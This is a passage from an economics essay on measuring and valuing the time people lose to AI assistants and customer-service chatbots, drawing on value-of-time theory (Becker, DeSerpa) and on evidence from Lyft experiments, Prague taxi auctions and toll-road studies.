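Hiding the option raises containment from 40% to 54%, while customers spend 65% more time. If everyone returns, the company doesn't save on staff, since human agents still handle 600 contacts. When some customers give up for good, containment rises again and the average time falls. Both measures seem to improve, although 150 people still have the wrong bill. A useful measure would add up all of a customer's contacts about the same problem and report unsolved problems separately. The company could add up the contacts from its logs, but to count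 the unsolved problems it would have to ask the customers who never came back.

Timed evidence of this kind is scarce, and much of the public case against service chatbots rests on anecdotes. *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a Groundwork Collaborative report by the policy researcher Chad Maisel and the economist Neale Mahoney, describes how one of the two men pursued an automatic refund that an airline had promised him. He first gave up when the airline's phone line warned of a wait of more than two hours. The next day he said "request refund" three times to an AI phone agent, which then hung up, though a simple containment measure would count that call as a success. A ten-minute chat ended with a wrong assurance that the money was on its way. Days later, he got the refund after another 22 minutes with a chatbot and then a human. In total, he spent about an hour on it.

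One refund doesn't show how often this happens. Alex Jacquez, Groundwork's policy chief, told Gioino (2026), in *Welcome to the ‘annoyance economy’*, that companies almost always use AI in customer service to get more money out of customers, but the article gives no measurements to support this. There is better documentation for US regulators' allegation that Comerica Bank deliberately dropped calls before customers could reach a representative. Jacquez pointed out that not everyone would call back. The case concerned phone lines rather than AI, but like the last column of the table, it depends on some customers giving up.

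### Diane Coyle's time tax

The economist Diane Coyle treats failures of this kind as part of a wider shift of work onto customers. In her 2024 column *The Digital Economy's Growing Time Tax*, she argues that digital technology lets companies hand customers tasks that employees used to do, which takes up the customers' time. Her examples include self-checkouts, tax software and chatbots that are asked questions they weren't built to answer.

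Suppose a cashier takes two minutes to ring up a customer's shopping, and the customer takes three minutes to do it on a machine. The shop pays for fewer hours of work, so its measured productivity rises, but the figures don't include the customer's extra minute. Coyle proposes a measure, GDP-H, that would cover such unpaid activity.

Coyle's baseline is service from a human agent, so her argument depends on how good that service was. A chatbot that answers in one minute is better than a person who answers after forty. She grants that self-checkouts may shorten queues and that tax software may save people time and money. She finds little evidence that consumers have gained from these technologies, but this doesn't show that they have lost. By March 2025 she was more cautious. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why is it so hard to measure AI’s effects on productivity?* (2025) quotes her as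 saying that it would take better data to tell whether AI saves time or imposes a time tax.

### How much of the $165 billion concerns AI?

Maisel and Mahoney put a much larger number on everyday hassles. They estimate that the "annoyance economy" costs Americans at least $165 billion a year in wasted time and lost money. For the time, they multiplied the hours people spend on each activity by average hourly earnings. Stevens (2026), in *How Much The Annoyance Economy Is Costing Consumers*, passes on an itemised version from USA Today that adds up to $166 billion:

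| Item | Billions of dollars a year | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Junk fees | 90.0 | money |
| Phone scams | 25.4 | money |
| Dealing with health insurance administration | 21.6 | time |
| Waiting for medical services | 19.4 | time |
| Robocalls | 8.0 | time |
| Waiting for government services | 1.6 | time |

Time accounts for only about $51 billion of this, or 31%. None of the items is specifically about AI, and only the health insurance item covers customer service. Its $21.6 billion figure comes from a study published in 2020, so any chatbots involved in the calls to insurers predated those built on today's language models.

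The report discusses AI only through anecdotes and a warning that it is "already supercharging" the tactics companies use, so the $165 billion figure doesn't measure the cost of bad AI. In The Star's *The ‘annoyance economy’ is more than just annoying* (2026), Mahoney predicts that scammers will benefit more from AI than the people trying to detect them. He may be right, but that would be a future harm, and mostly a financial one.

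Groundwork Collaborative also reports that Americans spend 60% more time on the phone with customer service than two decades ago, based on the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for how they spent a day. A caption in Gioino's article misstates this as a 60% rise in waiting times. People may instead be making more calls, or having longer conversations once somebody answers. Most of the two decades also passed before companies had language models to answer calls.

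### What better surveys and logs would record

Some newer surveys ask better questions. *The hidden cost of workslop* relies on what people remember of a month, while *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, asked employees about the past work week. They could report how many hours each AI tool they used had saved or lost them. The survey also asked how much time they had spent on colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, so it covers losses to recipients as well as savings and losses to users. But the 412 respondents were only 15.8% of the company's employees, and people with no strong feelings about AI may have been less likely to respond.

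*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) breaks the question down further. Workers first gave their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time, and then estimated how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks. Someone who does 35 hours of actual work over five days and saves 30 minutes a day on reports has saved about 7% of their working time. People can probably answer a question about reports more accurately than one about their whole job, but they still have to imagine how long the reports would have taken without AI.

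Other surveys measure time saved and time lost in different units, which can't be combined. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), a survey of software organisations, 54.5% of respondents said that generative AI saved them at least four hours a week, 36.4% agreed that excessive iterations required more review, and 34% found prompting difficult and time-consuming. It would be wrong to lower the four-hour figure because of these complaints, since some respondents may already have subtracted their review time, and the percentages don't measure how much time was lost.

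Logs record anything that leaves a timestamp without relying on people's memory, but they don't show whether someone is studying the screen or has walked away from it. Having people label a recording of their session soon afterwards helps with this, but it keeps the sample small. Mozannar's sessions each took about an hour and yielded about 12 minutes of labelled work.

Neither a longer questionnaire nor a more detailed log shows what would have happened without the AI. Mozannar and colleagues suggest running the same labelled sessions with Copilot switched off, to show which activities take up less time with it and which take up more. A company could run a similar test by sending a random tenth of its customers straight to a person and comparing how long each group takes to get the problem solved.

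For the economy as a whole, Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, propose that labour force surveys ask which tasks people do, how long they spend on them and which technologies they use, and that statisticians check the answers against time-use data and employers' records. A labour force survey would miss time lost outside work, such as an hour spent at home chasing an airline refund. A time-use diary could capture that hour, particularly if respondents noted whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

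## Economic theory of what an hour is worth

BetterUp priced an hour lost to workslop at the recipient's pay. For about a century, economists likewise took a person's wage as a fair approximation of the value of all their time, according to Goldszmidt, List and colleagues in *The Value of Time in the United States* (2020). In the 1960s, economists began to work out when this is correct. They were thinking of commuting, cooking and queues, so the AI examples below only illustrate their theory.

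### One budget for money and time

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker described a household as a small factory that combines goods with time. For example, seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, and getting a wrong bill corrected takes a phone and as much time as the company requires.

Suppose activity *i* uses *x*ᵢ units of goods at price *p*ᵢ and takes *t*ᵢ hours. A person has *T* hours available, works *H* of them at an hourly wage *w*, and has other income *V*. They can't spend more money or more time than they have:

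Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *V* + *wH*

Σ *t*ᵢ = *T* − *H*

If people can choose *H* freely, these limits are really one, because anyone short of money can get more by giving up time. Replacing *H* in the first equation with *T* − Σ *t*ᵢ gives

Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *w* Σ *t*ᵢ = *V* + *wT*.

The right-hand side, which Becker calls full income, is what the person would have if they worked every available hour. The left-hand side is what they spend it on. Each activity costs the price of its goods plus the wage *w* for every hour it takes, so an hour saved is worth *w*.

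People adjust their working hours until another hour of free time is worth their hourly wage. Someone who earns $30 an hour but would pay $40 for another free hour will cut their working hours. As they gain free time, each extra hour is worth less to them, and they stop cutting when it is worth $30. The relevant wage is the after-tax wage, as Small (2012) notes in *Valuation of Travel Time*.

Suppose a free chatbot takes 40 minutes to correct a bill, and a paid helpline takes 10 minutes and charges $12. For someone who takes home $30 an hour, the chatbot costs $20 in time and the helpline costs $17 in time and money. For someone who takes home $15 an hour, the chatbot costs $10 and the helpline $14.50. The two options cost the same at $24 an hour, so people who take home more than that should choose the helpline and people who take home less should choose the chatbot.

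Becker expected time to be worth less in the evenings and at weekends, when many firms are closed, except to workers who could earn premium pay then. He also roughly estimated that commuters valued their time at only about 40% of their hourly earnings. He couldn't tell whether this figure was so low because his assumptions were wrong or because people couldn't adjust their working hours smoothly.

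### DeSerpa's three values of time

In Becker's model, time matters only for what it produces, so the hours parents spend raising a child have no value in themselves. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, describes this as a key limitation that later economists identified. Under the model, an hour of proofreading would therefore cost the same as an hour of pleasant conversation.

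Other economists soon allowed for enjoyable or unpleasant work. If someone earns $30 an hour but would pay $5 to avoid the unpleasantness of an hour's work, the last hour of work is really worth $25 to them, and so is an hour of free time. In 1971 the economist DeSerpa added that many activities have a minimum duration. People would like to spend less time on them but can't. Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes, in *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, explain the three values that he defined:

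- The value of time as a resource is what a person would pay for an extra hour to use as they liked.
- The value of time in an activity, which DeSerpa called its value as a commodity, is what spending an hour on that activity is worth to the person in itself. It is negative if they dislike it.
- The value of saving time in an activity is what the person would pay to make its minimum duration an hour shorter.

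They are related by

value of saving time = value as a resource − value in the activity.

In symbols, this is *K*/*λ* = *μ*/*λ* − *U*ᵢ/*λ*, where *μ* is the extra well-being, or utility, from one more hour of total time, *U*ᵢ is the direct utility of one more hour in the activity, and *K* is the utility gained by shortening the activity's minimum time by an hour. Dividing by *λ*, the utility of one more dollar, converts each to money. When people choose their working hours, the value of time as a resource equals the wage plus the value of an hour of work in itself (−$5 in the example above).

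Suppose a user's time is worth $30 an hour as a resource. The amounts for each activity are made up.

| How the user spends the hour | Value as a resource | Value in the activity | Value of saving the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull checking of AI output | $30 | −$10 | $40 |
| Interesting work with an assistant | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| A conversation the user wouldn't shorten | $30 | $30 | $0 |

Saving an hour of checking is worth four times as much as saving an hour of interesting work, even though the user's wage is the same in both cases. The activity in the last row is leisure in DeSerpa's sense, meaning that people choose to spend more than the minimum time on it. Time spent on it isn't lost, even if the assistant makes it take longer.

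An AI system's design partly sets the minimum time a user must spend checking its output. For example, linked sources could save a user 3 minutes of checking, worth $2 at the rate in the table. The amount a user would pay to avoid an hour of checking may also have a ceiling. *Transport and time use* observes that people can delegate housework but not travel, and checking can sometimes be delegated. If a colleague could do it equally well for $25 an hour, the user would have no reason to pay $40 to avoid it, but sometimes only the user knows what the output should say.

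The same relation can be used to value the trade that METR's developers may have made when they replaced 100 minutes of work without AI with 119 easier minutes with it. Suppose their time is worth $30 an hour as a resource and the minutes with AI are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The 119 minutes then cost $59.50. The 100 minutes without AI cost the same if the developer would pay $5.70 an hour to avoid the extra effort. The developer is better off with the slower method only if they would pay more than that.

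### Where the wage stops being a good guide

The wage works best as a measure of the employer's loss. When a fault wastes an hour of paid work, the employer has bought an hour and got nothing for it. Mackie and colleagues recommend pricing such time at the wage before tax plus overheads, so BetterUp's use of salaries gives a reasonable, perhaps slightly low, estimate of the employer's loss. The wage is exactly right only if the worker would have used the whole hour productively, produced nothing during the delay, and normally produces work worth exactly what they are paid. The second condition fails when a developer works on something else while an agent runs. Mackie and colleagues think the errors roughly cancel out in business travel, but nobody has shown that they do for AI.

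The employee's loss can be quite different. If they go home at the usual time, their only loss may be some frustration. If they stay late without extra pay, they lose an hour of their own time, and the employer may lose nothing.

Many people can't choose their hours. Small cites evidence that workers often have to change jobs to change how much they work. Someone who earns $30 an hour but would like to work less might pay $45 for a free hour. Someone who can't get enough shifts might be willing to work for $12 an hour, and would pay no more than about $12 to save one. Fixed hours can therefore make an hour worth more or less than the wage. Mackie and colleagues give two other reasons why an hour of an employee's own time tends to be worth less than the wage. Tax takes part of the wage, and many earners share the rest with a family.

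A person without a paid job has no wage to use, but valuing their hours at zero for that reason would be a mistake. Becker reasoned that unemployed people's time is less valuable because they forgo less by spending it, which would explain why they spend more time fishing and watching television. In DeSerpa's model, an hour is valuable to anyone who has too few of them, so a parent at home with small children might pay more to save an hour than an office worker would. Small finds it puzzling that students and retired people seem to value their time less than people in mid-career, since one might expect people to even out the value of their time over a lifetime.

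As people tire, they will pay more to avoid each additional hour. The third hour of checking is usually worse than the first, so someone might pay $35 to avoid the first hour and $50 to avoid the third. A tired person may also work badly afterwards, and timing only the checking would miss that loss. Small describes a formula for business travel that includes productivity lost to fatigue, but analysts usually leave that term out for lack of data. Becker returned to fatigue in a later paper, *A Theory of the Production and Allocation of Effort*, which covers the effect of long hours on both tiredness and earnings.

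Deadlines change the cost of a lost minute more abruptly. In the models Small reviews, commuters bear one cost for each minute of travel and another for each minute they arrive late. A conventional assumption, based roughly on measurements, is that a minute of lateness costs twice as much as a minute of travel. A delay that makes someone late therefore costs three times as much per minute as one that doesn't, because each minute adds both travel time and lateness.

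If every minute lost on the 20-minute task fell after a deadline and so cost three times as much, the net gain would shrink from $3 to 60 cents per use. Some deadlines are even stricter, such as a tax return due at midnight, where the first late minute may bring the whole penalty and the next minute may add nothing to it.

When delays are unpredictable, people also lose time when nothing goes wrong, because they start early to be safe. The 20-minute task takes 14 minutes on average with AI, but a careful user with a deadline has to set aside 28 minutes.

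Lost time often comes in pieces too short to use. A user can do something else during a single thirty-minute wait, but usually not during thirty separate one-minute waits. The short waits are then fully lost, while the user may lose very little from the long one.

Mackie and colleagues argue that saving people a minute here and there has value, although some people think it is worthless because nobody can do anything with a minute. Suppose spare time is useful only in blocks of five minutes, and people's leftover time is spread evenly between zero and five minutes. Saving everyone one minute takes one person in five over the threshold. That person gains five usable minutes and the other four gain none, which averages one minute each. People also benefit without noticing the saving, just as shoppers gain from slightly lower prices they haven't spotted. The argument works only if the saved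 minute can be added to other spare time. It can for someone working through a list of tasks, who finishes the list a minute sooner, but perhaps not for someone whose day consists of fixed appointments.

### Whose value of time should count?

What a person would pay to save a minute depends on how much the minute matters to them and how much the money does:

value of a minute = utility of a minute / utility of a dollar

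An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poorer one, so the rich person will pay more to save a minute that matters equally to both. Adding up what each user would pay therefore gives more weight to the rich user's minute. Using a single value for everyone avoids this but departs from what each user would pay.

Suppose an organisation has to choose one AI system for two users. Nadia would pay $1 to save a minute and Tom would pay 25 cents. The standard value of a minute saved is the average, 62.5 cents.

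| Per week | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's lost minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Tom's lost minutes | 20 | 6 |
| Total lost minutes | 25 | 18 |
| Cost at each user's own value | $10.00 | $13.50 |
| Cost at the standard value | $15.63 | $11.25 |

System A is better at the users' own values and System B is better at the standard value.

The efficiency argument for System A is that Nadia could compensate Tom. Compared with System B, it saves her 7 minutes a week, worth $7 to her, and takes 14 minutes more of Tom's time, worth $3.50 to him. If she paid him $5, both would prefer System A. But if she doesn't pay, Tom still loses 14 minutes a week, even though she could have compensated him.

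The case for using each user's own value of time is stronger when users pay for the improvement. Suppose a faster version would save each user 10 minutes a month. Tom values the 10 minutes at $2.50, so he would rather keep his money than pay $4 more a month, even though the standard value of $6.25 would justify the increase. If the improvement cost $8 a month, the standard value would not justify it even for Nadia, who would pay $10. *Should values of time be differentiated?* (2018) describes the same problem in public transport, where a standard value can justify faster buses although the passengers, who are poorer than average, would prefer lower fares.

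The fairness argument for a standard value of time is that earning less doesn't make a person's time less important. Mackie and colleagues show that adding up what people would pay gives more weight to the well-being of people with higher incomes. They prefer equal weights, on the principle of one person, one vote. A company that allocated support by willingness to pay would give its best support to rich customers and a slow chatbot to everyone else.

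Becker's analysis of queues complicates the fairness argument, because people with low wages can be better off waiting than paying. When a scarce good is free, people queue for it, and the time they spend waiting is worth more for high earners. In the billing example, replacing the free chatbot with the $12 helpline would save everyone half an hour but leave the person on $15 an hour $4.50 worse off. Queues are still wasteful, because the supplier gets the money a customer pays, but nobody benefits from the time a customer spends waiting.

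A standard value can also be unfair when people differ in how much they mind losing time. Rizzi and Steimetz show in *On Using Standard Values of Time in Project Appraisal* that it then gives the most weight to those who mind least. Suppose Nadia and Tom earn the same, but Nadia is always rushing to meet deadlines and Tom has a quiet job. Tom's lower value of 25 cents then reflects his quiet job, not poverty, and treating his minutes like hers favours him even though he gains less from each minute saved.

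Rizzi and Steimetz propose removing only the effect of income. They divide how much a minute matters to each person by the average usefulness of a dollar, instead of by its usefulness to that person. System B is better if Tom's minutes matter as much as Nadia's and he would pay less only because he is poorer, but System A is better if they have the same income. The systems tie when a minute matters half as much to Tom as to Nadia, since 5 + 20 × 0.5 and 12 + 6 × 0.5 both equal 15. It is hard to find out how much a minute matters to someone, because their choices reveal only how much it matters relative to a dollar. Separating the two requires further assumptions, for example that income affects how much a dollar matters but not how much a minute does.

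According to *Should values of time be differentiated?*, whether values of time should vary with income depends on who pays and who benefits. If prices stay fixed and travellers keep the benefit, the paper recommends removing income differences. If fares can change, or if landlords and operators gain the benefit through higher prices, it recommends using what people would pay. By the same reasoning, a tax-funded benefits office choosing a chatbot should remove income differences, while a company deciding whether to charge subscribers for a faster model should use the subscribers' own values.

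The paper does not accept a single value for all kinds of time in either case. Mackie and colleagues likewise say that one value is right only if a minute of travel matters equally to every income group, which has to be checked. Swedish data in the 2018 paper suggest that the kind of time affects group averages more than income does. Removing income differences changed the average value for any type of trip by at most 18%, and large differences between types of trip remained. Sweden has unusually equal incomes, so the effect could be larger elsewhere. But an evaluator who knows nothing about users' incomes can still assign different values to waiting while blocked, dull checking and interesting work. Ignoring those differences would probably lose more accuracy than ignoring income.

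## Estimates from real choices and surveys, and their biases

To put a dollar value on the time users spend blocked and waiting, or doing dull checking, an evaluator needs to know what people will give up to avoid it. Economists estimate this by observing people who can buy time, or by asking people whether they would buy it.

Small, Winston and Yan (2005) used both real choices and survey answers in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists’ Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, which studied Los Angeles commuters who could pay a toll to use uncongested express lanes. The questionnaire, reproduced in a supplement, includes a choice between 25 minutes in the free lanes and 15 minutes in the express lanes for $3.75. Paying $3.75 to save ten minutes comes to $22.50 an hour, so a commuter who picks the express lanes values an hour at $22.50 or more, and one who stays in the free lanes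 values it at less.

That reading leaves out reliability. In the same question, the free lanes had unexpected delays of ten minutes or more one day in five, and the express lanes one day in twenty. If every delay lasted exactly ten minutes, the express lanes would save another minute and a half on average, and the dividing line would fall to about $19.60.

One answer gives only an upper or lower limit. To get an actual value, researchers vary the minutes and the dollars across many choices and estimate how strongly each affects what people pick:

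value of a minute = effect of one more minute / effect of one more dollar

If an extra minute deters as many people as an extra 40 cents, a minute is worth 40 cents and an hour $24. The result is a revealed preference if the choices are real and a stated preference if they are hypothetical.

### The Lyft experiments

Real choices are hard to interpret because prices and waits usually move together. When many people want a taxi at once, fares go up and cars take longer to come, so it is hard to tell which put a customer off. Goldszmidt and colleagues avoided this problem by working with Lyft, the ride-hailing company, to vary fares and waits at random.

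The first experiment ran for eight weeks from December 2015 in nine US cities. Lyft randomly assigned 37% of its users there to six groups. One saw normal prices and waits, and the other five saw a higher price, a lower price, a longer wait, or a longer wait combined with either price change. To lengthen a wait, Lyft removed the nearest drivers from the queue, which added an average of 1.6 minutes to the normal wait of 3.1 minutes. To change the price, it adjusted the multiplier it applies at busy times, so completed rides cost about 2.5% more or 2% less. The 720,059 customers in the experiment opened the app 5.2 million times.

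A 1% longer wait reduced ride requests by 0.043%, and a 1% higher price reduced them by 0.594%, about 14 times as much. For the average ride, 1% of the price was 13.8 cents and 1% of the wait was 1.85 seconds, so waiting 1.85 seconds longer had the same effect as paying about one cent more. That works out to $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, with a confidence interval from $16.71 to $22.19. It is about 75% of the average after-tax wage in those cities, and roughly equal to the median after-tax wage.

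The calculation needs one assumption, that someone who doesn't take a Lyft doesn't care how long the wait for one is. Economists call this weak complementarity. Under this assumption, the discount that would win back a customer put off by a longer wait measures how much that customer values avoiding the extra wait. Goldszmidt and colleagues didn't need to know anyone's wage or working hours.

A second experiment in spring 2017 added 9.7 million sessions, for a total of more than 14 million. Lyft lengthened waits by at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds in randomly chosen places and hours but didn't randomize prices, so the experiment couldn't yield a dollar value by itself. The $19.38 estimate therefore comes from the 5.2 million sessions of the first experiment. But customers in the second experiment responded to longer waits almost exactly as strongly as in the first.

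The value varied a lot with the circumstances:

| Circumstances of the ride | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| Weekday, 6–10 am | $26.71 |
| Weekday, 10 am–4 pm | $18.76 |
| Weekday, 4–7 pm | $22.12 |
| Weekday, 7–11 pm | $13.62 |
| Weekend, 7–11 pm | $15.04 |
| Downtown | $21.64 |
| Outside downtown | $17.88 |
| Within 50 metres of public transport | $23.81 |
| More than 800 metres from public transport | $10.88 |
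| Seattle (highest city) | $27.08 |
| Atlanta (lowest city) | $11.24 |

The value averaged nearly $20 on weekdays and about $18 at weekends. That gap could be chance, as could the differences between cities, although values tended to be higher where wages were higher. The differences between hours of the day are clearer. Lyft didn't randomise when or where people opened the app, so morning riders may be different people from evening riders. Goldszmidt and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could. The time-of-day pattern remained, but they think the downtown premium may partly reflect who travels there.

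We shouldn't be too confident in $19.38 an hour as a general figure for ride apps, despite its precision. Goldszmidt and colleagues mention a 2019 study of Uber riders in Houston, by the economist Castillo, that estimated about $2 a minute, or $120 an hour. There is good reason to trust that study less, because it observed market prices and waits instead of randomising them and relied on a model of the whole market. Even so, its estimate is about six times as high for people doing much the same thing.

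### Taxi auctions in Prague

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied the taxi app Liftago. When a rider in Prague requests a trip, the app typically asks four nearby drivers for bids. The rider then sees each driver's price and waiting time and picks one bid or none. If the cars and drivers are otherwise alike, a rider who takes a $9 taxi arriving in four minutes over an $8 taxi arriving in nine has paid a dollar to save five minutes, or $12 an hour.

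Across 1.9 million requests, riders valued an hour of waiting at $13.21 on average according to the paper's introduction, and at $14.05 according to its detailed results. Both figures are well above Prague's average wage at the time, about $9.50 an hour. But riders who answered a survey by the platform earned $15.23 an hour on average, so they valued an hour of waiting at slightly less than their hourly earnings.

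Nobody randomised the drivers' bids, so this estimate depends more on a statistical model than Lyft's does. But the same riders appear repeatedly in the data, so Buchholz and colleagues could estimate a value for each person. The top quarter of riders valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Riders who were sensitive to price but not to waiting valued an hour at $4.91, and those with the opposite preferences valued it at $22.76. Lasting differences between riders explained far more of the variation than the time of day or the neighbourhood did. The fourfold gap between Nadia and Tom in the earlier example is therefore realistic, even among customers of a single taxi app.

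### Real tolls and hypothetical tolls

Governments mostly rely on surveys. The UK's current values of travel time come entirely from stated-preference surveys, according to *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, a review for the country's transport ministry (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025). Surveys are cheap, and researchers can set the times and prices in the questions so that they aren't correlated. They can also ask about things nobody sells yet. Before building anything, an AI company could ask users what they would pay for answers that take half as long to check.

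The obvious weakness of surveys is that respondents don't have to pay. Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, compared real and hypothetical choices on two toll roads in southern California. Drivers' actual lane choices implied median values of $20 to $40 an hour, and answers to hypothetical questions implied about half that. On one road, 522 people reported real trips and 81 answered the hypothetical questions, but only 55 did both, so some of the gap could come from comparing different people. On the other road, most people answered both kinds of question in the same phone call, and the gap was about the same.

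When surveys give a lower value of time than real choices do, the estimate from real choices may be the misleading one. Suppose a driver pays $5 for a lane that saves ten minutes, believing that it saves twenty. A researcher who measures the actual saving calculates a value of $30 an hour, while the driver thinks they are paying $15. A survey avoids this error by stating how many minutes would be saved, but Dixit, Jian and colleagues (2019) warn in *Eliciting travel time perceptions and exploring its impact on value of time* that people's distorted sense of time can also bias stated preferences.

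For AI tools this error could be very large. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues got almost none of the time savings that others had predicted. If someone pays $20 a month for an assistant that they think saves two hours, they are paying $10 for each hour they expect to save. If it saves only ten minutes, dividing the price by the measured time gives $120 an hour, which reflects their optimism more than the value of their time.

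Real choices don't always give values twice as high as hypothetical ones, so doubling every survey estimate would be a poor correction. Dekker and colleagues describe a study in northern England that tracked people's journeys by GPS and got values similar to those from the national survey. In a Sydney study, real choices gave a somewhat higher value for driving time than hypothetical ones, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

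A more basic problem is that some respondents never trade time against money. In the British survey of 2014/15, 26% made the same kind of choice every time. Someone who always takes the cheapest option shows only that the survey never offered them a good enough deal on time. A later Dutch survey offered a wider range of deals, including some extreme ones, and only 7% of its respondents made the same kind of choice every time.

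### Who gets counted

People who open a taxi app may be in more of a hurry than other people, or than they usually are themselves, which would make the Lyft estimate too high. Goldszmidt and colleagues checked this by looking at the customers who had used Lyft most in the previous four weeks, reasoning that frequent riders can't always be in a hurry. These riders' value of time was about 20% below the main estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population did not meaningfully change the estimate. The Prague sample was clearly selected by income, since surveyed riders earned about 60% more than the average resident.

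Survey samples, by contrast, tend to give values that are too low. Members of internet panels, who fill in questionnaires for a euro or two, often have time to spare. Dekker and colleagues report that the values from such a panel in an earlier Dutch study were so low that the researchers recruited a new sample by approaching travellers during their journeys. Norwegian researchers gave their panel members less weight for the same reason. In Norway, people who answered while travelling also gave higher values, possibly because a slow journey is more annoying while it is happening.

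An AI provider that studied its own paying customers would have a sample biased in two ways. Subscribers expect the product to save them time, and those who lost the most time to it may have already cancelled. A study of who clicks on a faster paid version would miss the people who cancelled.

### Time that never enters the decision

A choice shows what someone's time is worth to them only if they considered time when choosing. *Time Cost Consideration*, a draft paper on consumer psychology, reports that when people described a recent decision and what drove it, nearly 74% had not considered time costs, while fewer than 33% had ignored money. Participants also rated time as less than half as important as money.

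Suppose half of all customers value an hour at $30 and the other half never notice how long a product will take to use. If both halves respond equally to price, the average response to time is half what it would be if everyone noticed, so the estimated value of an hour is $15. The second group loses just as much time as the first, but their inattention lowers the estimate, which would therefore understate the harm.

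*Time Cost Consideration* accepts that some people ignore time because they care more about money. But it argues that time is easy to overlook regardless, because people don't see themselves spending it as they do with money, they get more of it every day, and it is hard to budget. The 74% figure also relies on people's own accounts of why they chose something, which may be incomplete.

Neglect of time is less of a worry in the Lyft and Prague studies, because both apps displayed the wait next to the ride. An AI chat window shows no estimate of how long an answer will take to check. The evidence on how people weigh time suggests that many users would not consider checking time when choosing between two assistants, even if they would resent it afterwards.

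### Comfort, urgency and reliability

The value of a minute measured in one setting includes how unpleasant and inconvenient that minute is. Lyft customers valued an hour at $19.04 in dry weather, $23.10 in rain and $26.56 in snow, though there was too little snow to measure the last value well. The high value on weekday mornings presumably reflects people who have to be at work. Yet Small and colleagues asked commuters whether their arrival times were flexible and found no clear effect of flexibility on whether they paid the toll. They suspect that other features of people's jobs obscured the effect.

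Reliability can inflate the estimate further. In the toll-road studies that Brownstone and Small reviewed, researchers measured unreliability as the extra time a bad journey takes compared with a typical one. They estimated that commuters would pay 95% to 140% as much to cut a minute of that extra time as to cut a minute from the typical journey. On one road, reliability accounted for a third of the express lanes' advantage, so an analyst who attributed the whole toll to minutes saved would overstate the value of a minute by about half.

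The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If users pay extra for an assistant that is both faster and less erratic, only part of the extra payment is for speed.

### Gains and losses

People often dislike losing ten minutes more than they like gaining ten. Surveys test for this by offering different trades, such as paying more for a faster trip than usual or accepting a slower one for a discount. If a traveller would pay $10 an hour to save time but want $40 an hour to give it up, an estimate from gains alone is a quarter of one from losses alone.

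The British study of 2014/15 allowed for such a difference and then removed it by taking the geometric mean of the two values. In the made-up example, this is the square root of 10 × 40, or $20. The most recent Dutch study looked for the effect and found none. Dekker and colleagues also report a suspicion that very simple survey questions, which show only a time and a price, encourage people to treat changes as gains and losses. So researchers largely agree on the direction of the bias, but its size may depend a good deal on the questionnaire.

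The Lyft estimate probably isn't a price for losses, although the experiments only ever lengthened waits. Customers saw only the longer wait, not the shorter one they would otherwise have had, so most probably didn't experience it as a loss. An AI user who is used to ten-second answers and suddenly has to wait a minute is more likely to experience the extra time as a loss. If the aim is to compensate that user for lost time, the right measure is arguably the amount they would accept for it, and a value based on what people pay to save time could be too low.

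### Do sixty lost minutes add up to a lost hour?

AI systems often waste a little time for a great many people. How serious the total loss is depends on whether a minute lost by each of 60 people is as bad as an hour lost by one.

Surveys often find a lower value per minute for small time savings than for large ones. In the British study, the value of an hour varied so much with the size of the saving that the analysts had to pick one size, and they chose ten minutes. Analysts in Denmark and Sweden also chose ten minutes. Dekker and colleagues call any such choice arbitrary. The Dutch study, however, found no effect of size.

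The second Lyft experiment, which used real choices, suggests that people value each minute more when the delay is longer. A 1% longer wait reduced requests by 0.027% when Lyft added at least one minute, by 0.037% when it added at least two and a half, and by 0.053% when it added at least four. Part of this rise occurs because 1% of a longer wait is more seconds. But when Goldszmidt and colleagues converted the results to dollars, using the price responses from the first experiment, the value per minute was still highest for the largest delay in every city they could test. This fits poorly with the model behind the $19.38 estimate, which assumes that each further minute of waiting matters less than the one before. A model without that assumption gave only a slightly higher value.

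If longer delays do cost more per minute, one person losing an hour is worse than 60 people losing a minute each. Suppose the first lost minute costs 30 cents and each further minute costs a cent more than the last. The 60 people then lose $18 in total, while the one person loses $35.70.

Many transport economists nevertheless favour a constant value per minute. One reason is Mackie and colleagues' argument that a saved minute, added to leftover time, sometimes completes a usable block. Another is consistency. If an AI company releases six updates that each add ten seconds to every answer, an evaluator who ignores losses of less than 30 seconds will judge all six harmless, even though users now wait a minute longer. The same evaluator would count the loss if a single update added the full minute. With a constant value, the total loss is the same however the company divides up the change.

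The survey evidence against valuing small time savings is also weaker than it looks. *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel* (Daly, Tsang and Rohr, 2013) reviewed how eleven governments treat small savings and concluded that the shortcomings of hypothetical choices are a strong reason to return to studying real ones. A survey respondent may well treat a two-minute saving as too small to bother with, or assume that traffic will cancel it out. People can't dismiss two minutes so easily when they are on the road or waiting for a car. Lyft's customers reacted to an average of 1.6 extra minutes, which they couldn't have done if small delays didn't matter to them. In Prague, Buchholz and colleagues found that the chance of a rider picking a taxi fell almost in a straight line as the wait grew, as a constant value of time predicts. Most of those waits were between four and eight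 minutes, so we can't tell from this study whether the same pattern holds over an hour.

Austroads (2011), the road agencies' research body, reports that project evaluations in Australia and New Zealand made no distinction between small and substantial time savings. The same rule seems a sensible default for AI, at least for waits of a few minutes. The worst alternative is a cut-off below which lost time counts for nothing. In the 20-minute task, each failure wastes 8 minutes, and a million tasks waste 40,000 hours, worth about $775,000 at the Lyft value. Raising the cut-off from five minutes to ten would reduce the counted loss from $775,000 to zero.

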